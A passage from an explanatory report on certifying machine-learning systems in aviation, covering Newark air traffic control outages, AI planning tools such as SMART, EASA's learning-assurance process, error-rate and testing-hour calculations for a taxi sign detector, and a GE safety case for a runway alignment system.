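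Muntean's *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes* gives the account of the FedEx flight. Transferring a flight to another controller is a good fallback if that controller does not depend on the same failed line. The backup worked on 11 May, two nights after the FAA installed a software update, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar online*. The backup line had existed all along, but the automatic switch to it had not worked. The FAA (2025) says in its statements on Newark that it still slowed traffic briefly that day while it checked that the backups were working properly.

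The outages also left fewer controllers available for the next one. After the first, five to seven controllers took trauma leave from an already short-staffed unit, according to WHYY's *FAA extends flight limits at Newark airport into June*. On 28 April the FAA said that the equipment was working again but staffing problems were still slowing traffic. In May it listed 22 fully certified controllers for the Newark area. A contingency plan that relies on controllers working by hand therefore has to allow for some of them being unable to continue.

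The FAA later capped Newark at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and at 34 of each outside the construction period. The caps reflected the construction and the staff shortage as well as the outages, so they do not show how much the failed lines alone reduced capacity. The FAA also planned three new connections, a temporary backup system and a radar-processing hub in Philadelphia. The hub is the strongest of these measures because it removes the need for the feed from New York, while extra lines only make losing that feed less likely.

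Adding communication lines does not guarantee that they will fail independently. According to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), a circuit failed at the Philadelphia facility on 21 September 2026. Staff tried to switch to a backup line but found that a railway construction crew had cut it. The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast.

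### AI tools now reaching air traffic control

On the day of that outage, the FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI planning tool, around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to schedules and routes, but it does not separate aircraft. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* gives its aim as cutting delays and cancellations, not improving safety.

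EUROCONTROL has also built a machine-learning library that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, and delivered it to the system that manages traffic flow across Europe. EASA's example gives average network improvements of 4.6 to 6.1% in replays of traffic from three days in 2020. When EASA reported this, nobody had yet established how the model would handle abnormal inputs, such as an unknown airport or aircraft type.

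| Tool | What it may do | How people can reject its output | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Suggest changes to schedules and routes | FAA staff review every suggestion, and local managers may decline it | Existing traffic management systems |
| EUROCONTROL's spacing tool | Show the gap needed between landing aircraft | Controllers can leave a larger gap or hide the markers | Conservative models, then the distance rule |
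| EUROCONTROL's climb and descent predictor | Supply predictions for traffic forecasts | Flow managers can disregard the resulting forecast | The older calculation, with poorer performance |

SMART gives people the most time to reject a bad suggestion, because it plans hours, days or weeks ahead. But according to the FAA statement in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, local leadership makes that choice, not the individual controller who will handle the traffic. If SMART overestimates how many flights an area can take and managers accept the plan, the controller may discover the mistake only when the aircraft arrive. The controller can then refuse more flights from neighbouring areas, which must then hold them.

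The controllers' union distanced itself from SMART at its launch. Dave Riley, a retired controller quoted by Texas Public Radio, was not worried about the AI going out of control, because people would still separate the aircraft. He doubted that it would do much about the staff shortage. The shortage also affects the fallback, because if the FAA used SMART to fit more flights into the same airspace without adding controllers, fewer people would be free to cope when it failed. Before raising the number of flights, the FAA could simulate the planned traffic with SMART switched off and check that the controllers on duty could still handle the traffic.

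## What evidence must an applicant produce?

The applicant must show what the AI component is for, in which conditions it works, how often it is wrong, and why the aircraft stays safe when that happens. Tests can supply much of this evidence if the worst failure condition is minor or major, but not if it is catastrophic. Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet accepted another way to provide the missing evidence for a trained model.

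### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements through design to code, then up the right side through tests, each of which checks the matching level on the left. A neural network does not fit this diagram because its behaviour comes from data, so the data need the scrutiny that a written design would otherwise get.

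Learning assurance adds a second V to the V-shaped development cycle, forming a W. The first V ends with a trained model and the second with a model installed on the aircraft's computer.

| Step | What the applicant produces |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety, performance, security and interface requirements for the AI component |
| Data management | Data that cover the operational design domain (ODD), with a known origin and checked labels |
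| Training | The choice of model and training method, with records of both |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on data that played no part in training |
| Implementation | A version of the model that runs on the aircraft's computer |
| Verification of the installed model | Results from that version on that computer |
| Independent check | A review of whether the data and the learning process met their requirements |
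| Verification of requirements | Tests of the whole component against the first row |

The applicant verifies the model twice because developers usually change it before installation. For example, they may store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can alter some of its outputs. The ordinary software and hardware around the AI component go through the usual V-shaped development process in parallel.

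The W came out of a 2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes a second project, which covered the installed model and the safety assessment, using the company's traffic detection system as an example. Daedalean then used the process for its own products. In Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, the company's head of certification describes the process as a model "that we helped develop with EASA". The process has therefore been tried in practice, but a company with a different kind of product would test it more severely.

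The joint SAE and EUROCAE guidelines, ARP6983/ED-324, are expected to follow a similar sequence and to leave the code and chips that run the finished model to existing standards. Until the guidelines are available, EASA calls its methods "anticipated" means of compliance. It also commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find concrete methods, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

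### From the intended function to the data

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system for warning crews who are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network checks each image for the sign, and ordinary software decides whether to alert the crew.

The applicant first describes the task, the users and the conditions in which the whole system will operate. Engineers then turn those conditions into measurable parameters for the network, such as daylight, visibility and distance from the sign. EASA also expects parameters for the camera, including brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One range can depend on another, so the permitted distance might be shorter in rain. The network's operational design domain (ODD) is occasionally wider than the conditions for the whole system, because training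 on a broader range can improve the model.

Covering the combinations of parameters takes a lot of data. Six parameters, each divided into five ranges, would give 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to about 1.6 million. Some combinations cannot occur, and others are so rare that the applicant may have to create the images artificially. It must then show that these images resemble real ones closely enough.

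The applicant also writes requirements for the data's relevance, origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling, and for a record of every processing step. Accurate labels matter because if 2% of the test images are mislabelled, the test cannot reliably show that the network's error rate is below 2%.

EASA asks the applicant to classify sources of uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as having no pictures of snow-covered signs, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it will remain however many images the applicant collects. Learning assurance deals with epistemic uncertainty, while the safety assessment has to allow for aleatory uncertainty.

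Attackers can also exploit the data by poisoning the training set, putting a sticker on a sign so that the network misreads it, or querying the model repeatedly to find its weak points. EASA warns that protection against such attacks may become outdated faster than in other aviation equipment, because researchers are still discovering new attacks.

### From a safety target to an error rate

A test report usually gives a network's accuracy, while a safety assessment needs the probability of each failure. EASA therefore wants performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of those probabilities. Pai shows how to work backwards from the safety target to the metric.

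In Pai's example, a missing or false alert is a minor failure condition because the pilots are still supposed to look out for signs themselves. The limit for such failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The analysis allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight.

The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses any one image with probability p, and its misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

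P(sign missed) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The formula gives these results:

| Images the network misses | Signs the system misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the limit) |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ |

Pai allows the network to miss at most 10% of images, which leaves a margin. A network that misses one image in ten could thus be good enough, though this is hard to tell from the accuracy figure alone. The choice of formula also matters. Dmitriev and colleagues had earlier analysed the same system with a different approximation, requiring only five detections and allowing the network to miss 19% of images. By Pai's formula, that network would miss signs at about twice the permitted rate.

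Pai leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. Lowering the threshold from six detections to five would catch more signs but would also confirm more signs that are not there.

### Twelve images in about a second

The formula's weakest assumption is that the network's misses on successive images are independent. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to start detecting the sign at 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds to capture all 12 images. The images will be nearly identical, so a network that misses the sign in one is likely to miss it in the next.

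If the network always got all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. In a less extreme case, the network might miss 9% of images in normal light but 60% when the sun is low, which happens at one sign in 100. Its average miss rate would be under 10%, so it would meet the requirement for single images. But it would miss two thirds of the signs in low sun, or about one sign in 150 overall, which is 33 times the limit.

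Pai recognises that the images are not independent, but says that he uses the formula only to set requirements and that the applicant must verify the system with realistic sequences. This is a fair defence as long as the applicant also tests complete encounters with signs. The low-sun network would pass a test on individual images but fail one on encounters, and Pai's list contains a requirement for each. An authority that accepted the image test alone would approve a system that does not meet its safety target.

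### Will test results hold in service?

A network usually does better on its training data than on new data, a difference called the generalisation gap. EASA suggests that the applicant estimate the error rate in service by adding this gap to the error on the training data, and then build a margin into the performance requirements.

Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how much data this takes. If ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, the number of independent samples must be at least:

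n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The sign detector may miss at most 12.4% of images, and its test limit is 10%. Pai sets the margin ε at half the difference, 0.012, and δ at one in 1,000. The applicant then needs 26,393 independent images, which is feasible. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

The method is impractical for small error rates, because with ε at 10⁻⁵ the formula requires about 38 billion images. Pai calls the bound pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of data, and suggests that other methods could require fewer images if their assumptions are valid. The bound is useful in his example only because the system can tolerate a network that is often wrong.

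Even a valid bound covers only the average error over all inputs, and it holds only if the test data resemble the inputs the aircraft will encounter. EASA therefore asks the applicant to look for parts of the ODD where errors cluster. If errors cluster in low sun, for example, the applicant could collect more training images in those conditions, switch the system off in low sun, or add a sensor that does not depend on visible light.

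### How much failure-free testing is enough?

The three billion failure-free hours mentioned earlier come from a formula. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, an engineer needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%. This requires pn to be about 3, so n is about 3/p.

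| Worst failure condition | Limit per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A hundred simulators running day and night would take about four months to reach 300,000 hours. The same formula applies to other kinds of trial. An applicant would need 15,000 encounters without a miss to show directly that the sign detector misses no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, which is demanding but possible for a minor failure condition.

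The formula uses the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of images. Statisticians correct for related samples by dividing their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If a camera takes 3,000 images on each of 100 landings, the applicant has 300,000 images, but with a correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

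Another problem is that simulated flights may differ in wind, speed and time of day but share the same scenery, camera model and method of drawing rain. If the simulator leaves out reflections from wet tarmac, three billion simulated hours will contain no evidence about how the system handles them. Simulation is most useful for finding failures, especially in situations too dangerous to fly. An applicant who claims a rate of failure in service also needs real data showing how closely the simulator matches the world.

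### What can add to testing?

Architecture can reduce what the applicant has to prove about the network. If a conventional channel gives a wrong position once in a million uses and fails independently, the network can be wrong once in 1,000 uses and both will be wrong together only at a rate of 10⁻⁹. Supporting the network's rate takes about 3,000 independent trials. EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two items' errors are uncorrelated, but no practical test can do this at a rate of 10⁻⁹, as is also the case with dissimilar programs.

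Formal proof can cover every input in a defined set, including ones that nobody has tested. A proof might show that changing the brightness of an image by up to 5% never moves the estimated centreline by more than half a metre. But such a proof starts from a given image and does not show whether the original estimate for that image was right. Proofs also become harder as networks grow. For one taxiing network, developers shrank each camera image to 8 by 16 pixels, partly so that a verification tool could handle the network.

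Service history covers weather, dirt and unusual airports that a test programme may miss, but strictly it counts only for an unchanged model. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company locks its model after verification and could load improved versions from time to time. A retrained model may correct old errors and introduce new ones, so an applicant who wants to use the earlier version's flying hours as evidence has to explain why they still apply.

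### Trials with crews

Tests of the network alone do not show how crews will use it. EASA accepts reliance on an AI system but not over-reliance, which begins when users can no longer oversee the system. It wants the applicant's tests to verify that users can oversee it.

For the sign detector, an applicant could have ordinary crews taxi in a simulator, suppress some alerts without telling the crews, and count how many stop in time. A second group would taxi without the system. If the crews with the system noticed fewer signs themselves, the applicant could no longer assume that pilots were looking out, and the minor rating would be in doubt. Raising it to major would make the limit 100 times stricter, and the 10% requirement for the network would have to change too. Human factors trials therefore need to start while the applicant can still change the design.

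EASA also expects the applicant to identify which new skills users need and which existing ones they might lose, and to train them in both. The training should be more demanding when the AI makes some decisions itself.

### Monitoring after approval

The safety assessment continues after the system enters service. EASA asks the applicant to decide in advance which data to record, what values to expect, how far they may drift and how often to check them. For aircraft, some of these checks could become mandatory maintenance tasks. Existing rules require the holder of a design approval to investigate failures and report unsafe conditions. If a condition is unsafe, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive ordering operators to correct it.

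The records should show whether the design assumptions still hold. Pai assumed two signs per flight. If an airline's routes turned out to have six, the limit for each sign would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 7 × 10⁻⁵. By his formula, a network could then miss 10% of images and still comply, but not 12%.

Monitoring can overlook some failures, because a crew that never saw a sign cannot report that the system missed it. An operator could find such cases by comparing the recorded images and the aircraft's route with a map of the airport's signs. EASA asks for data on near misses as well as accidents, which would also help find these cases.

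### A runway alignment system at level A

Researchers at GE have examined a much harder case for the FAA. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume that it needs level A, which is above EASA's current ceiling for AI, in order to test their safety argument on a demanding case. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

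Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the network's training data. Each network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system, a computer that combines navigation data, compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The hazard assessment rates both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot is there to take over. The researchers trace these outcomes to failures inside the networks and propose requirements to deal with them.

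| Cause | Proposed protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, tilt or distortion in the image | Training data that include every known variation that could affect the output | Variations that nobody knows about |
| Images that have changed since training, for example after a new sensor | The input filter blocks them | How to define an abnormal image, and how to steer if all three filters block |
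| A wrong answer to a normal image | A failure announcement when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row | Two or three networks that agree on the same wrong answer |

The failure announcement is the weakest protection. The report does not give the length of a cycle. At 35 metres per second with a heading error of 2 degrees, an aircraft drifts sideways at about 1.2 metres per second, so ten cycles would allow 1.2 metres of drift at ten cycles a second, or 12 metres at one cycle a second. The announcement also turns wrong steering into a loss of steering, which is catastrophic too, so the system still needs a fallback. The announcement achieves little unless a pilot is present, in which case the applicant would have to show that the pilot can take over in time.

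The report does not require the three networks to have different designs or training data, so low sun or an unusual runway marking could mislead all three.

### How good is the evidence for it?

The example network was trained and tested on public data that other researchers collected in a flight simulator. The 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images all show one simulated runway, seen from the right wing of one type of aircraft. They provide no evidence about a second runway or about the cameras on the nose and left wing.

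The researchers score each network by its average squared error, which combines errors in position and heading, so lower is better. A network trained only on afternoon images scores 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. The network trained on all conditions scores between 2.7 and 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. Wider training data clearly help, but this network's error is still at least four times higher at night than in daylight.

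An applicant cannot use these scores in a safety assessment as they stand. An average squared position error of 16 could come from a network that is always 4 metres out, or from one that is perfect on 99 images and 40 metres out on the hundredth. Those two networks would need quite different protection. A more useful metric would be how often the error is large enough, and lasts long enough, to take the aircraft off the runway. The example requirements do not include this metric. They require the system to calculate the heading but do not specify how accurately, and they do not mention distance from the centreline.

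Paul and colleagues show how to organise the evidence for a level A system but do not claim to have produced it. They acknowledge much of what is missing, and list a model's failure probability, the representativeness of its data and the detection of its errors in flight as questions for further work.

### A safety argument or a process standard?

Paul and colleagues build their case on the Overarching Properties, three statements that should be true of any safe product.

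- **Intent:** the written requirements capture what the system should do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant lists premises under each property and attaches evidence to each premise. The FAA and NASA are considering the approach as an alternative means of compliance for software that does not fit existing standards. The applicant could use it for the neural network alone and keep DO-178C for everything else.

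Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, but they cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements. The researchers instead ask the applicant to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to prevent each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. Any omission would leave a gap in the argument where the network is most likely to behave in ways its developers did not expect.

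A process standard avoids some of these disputes. DO-178C lists objectives for each assurance level, so the applicant knows what to produce and different assessors should reach similar conclusions. However, a developer can complete every activity and still have an unsafe product, particularly if the activities were designed for another technology. An argument has to connect the evidence to the hazard, which would expose a test score that has no bearing on whether the aircraft stays on the runway. But it relies heavily on the assessor's judgment, and good writing can hide a weak premise. Two applicants might also have to meet quite different standards of proof.

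The two approaches work better together. The W-shaped process could supply the evidence on data, training and verification, and the argument could explain why that evidence is enough for a particular aircraft. But neither has a credible way to show that dangerous errors are rare enough for level A.

### What have authorities actually approved?

As of September 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the FAA or EASA had approved an airborne system based on machine learning for a safety-related function. Several applicants had come close, all with systems that advise or warn the crew.

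| System | Assurance level | What it does | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level | D | Suggests an altitude | Agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance |
| Daedalean's PilotEye, for aeroplanes | C | Warns of other traffic | Under FAA and EASA review in October 2025 |
| Daedalean's Ailumina Vista, for helicopters | C | Warns of other traffic | Application to EASA reported in May 2025 |
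| Runway overrun warning | Not stated | Warns that the aircraft may not stop in time | EASA approval expected before traffic detection |

Daedalean's two products, Ailumina Vista and PilotEye, have the best-documented path to certification. In May 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the company had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design, to install Ailumina Vista in helicopters. In June, AIN (2025) reported that the authorities had completed two of four planned audits and that approval of both products was expected by the end of the year. In October, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

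EASA had said it might certify a traffic detection system early in 2026, and Dubois had expected the runway overrun warning to be certified first. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported no approval of either. An approval may have gone unannounced, but the first company to receive one would have strong reason to publicise it.

The delay need not mean that the authorities found a fault, because they are working out the method as they apply it and Daedalean has also changed owners. The new owner, Destinus, plans to use the technology in defence products as well, but Aerospace Testing International reports that the civil work will continue.

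PilotEye is a plausible first case because its role is limited. It adds to existing traffic warning systems by looking for birds, gliders and parachutes, and it does not steer the aircraft. If it misses something, the crew may still see it. Five hundred aircraft each flying 300 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in two years. That would be enough to support the limit for a major failure condition if the model stayed the same, nothing went wrong and someone could count the misses.
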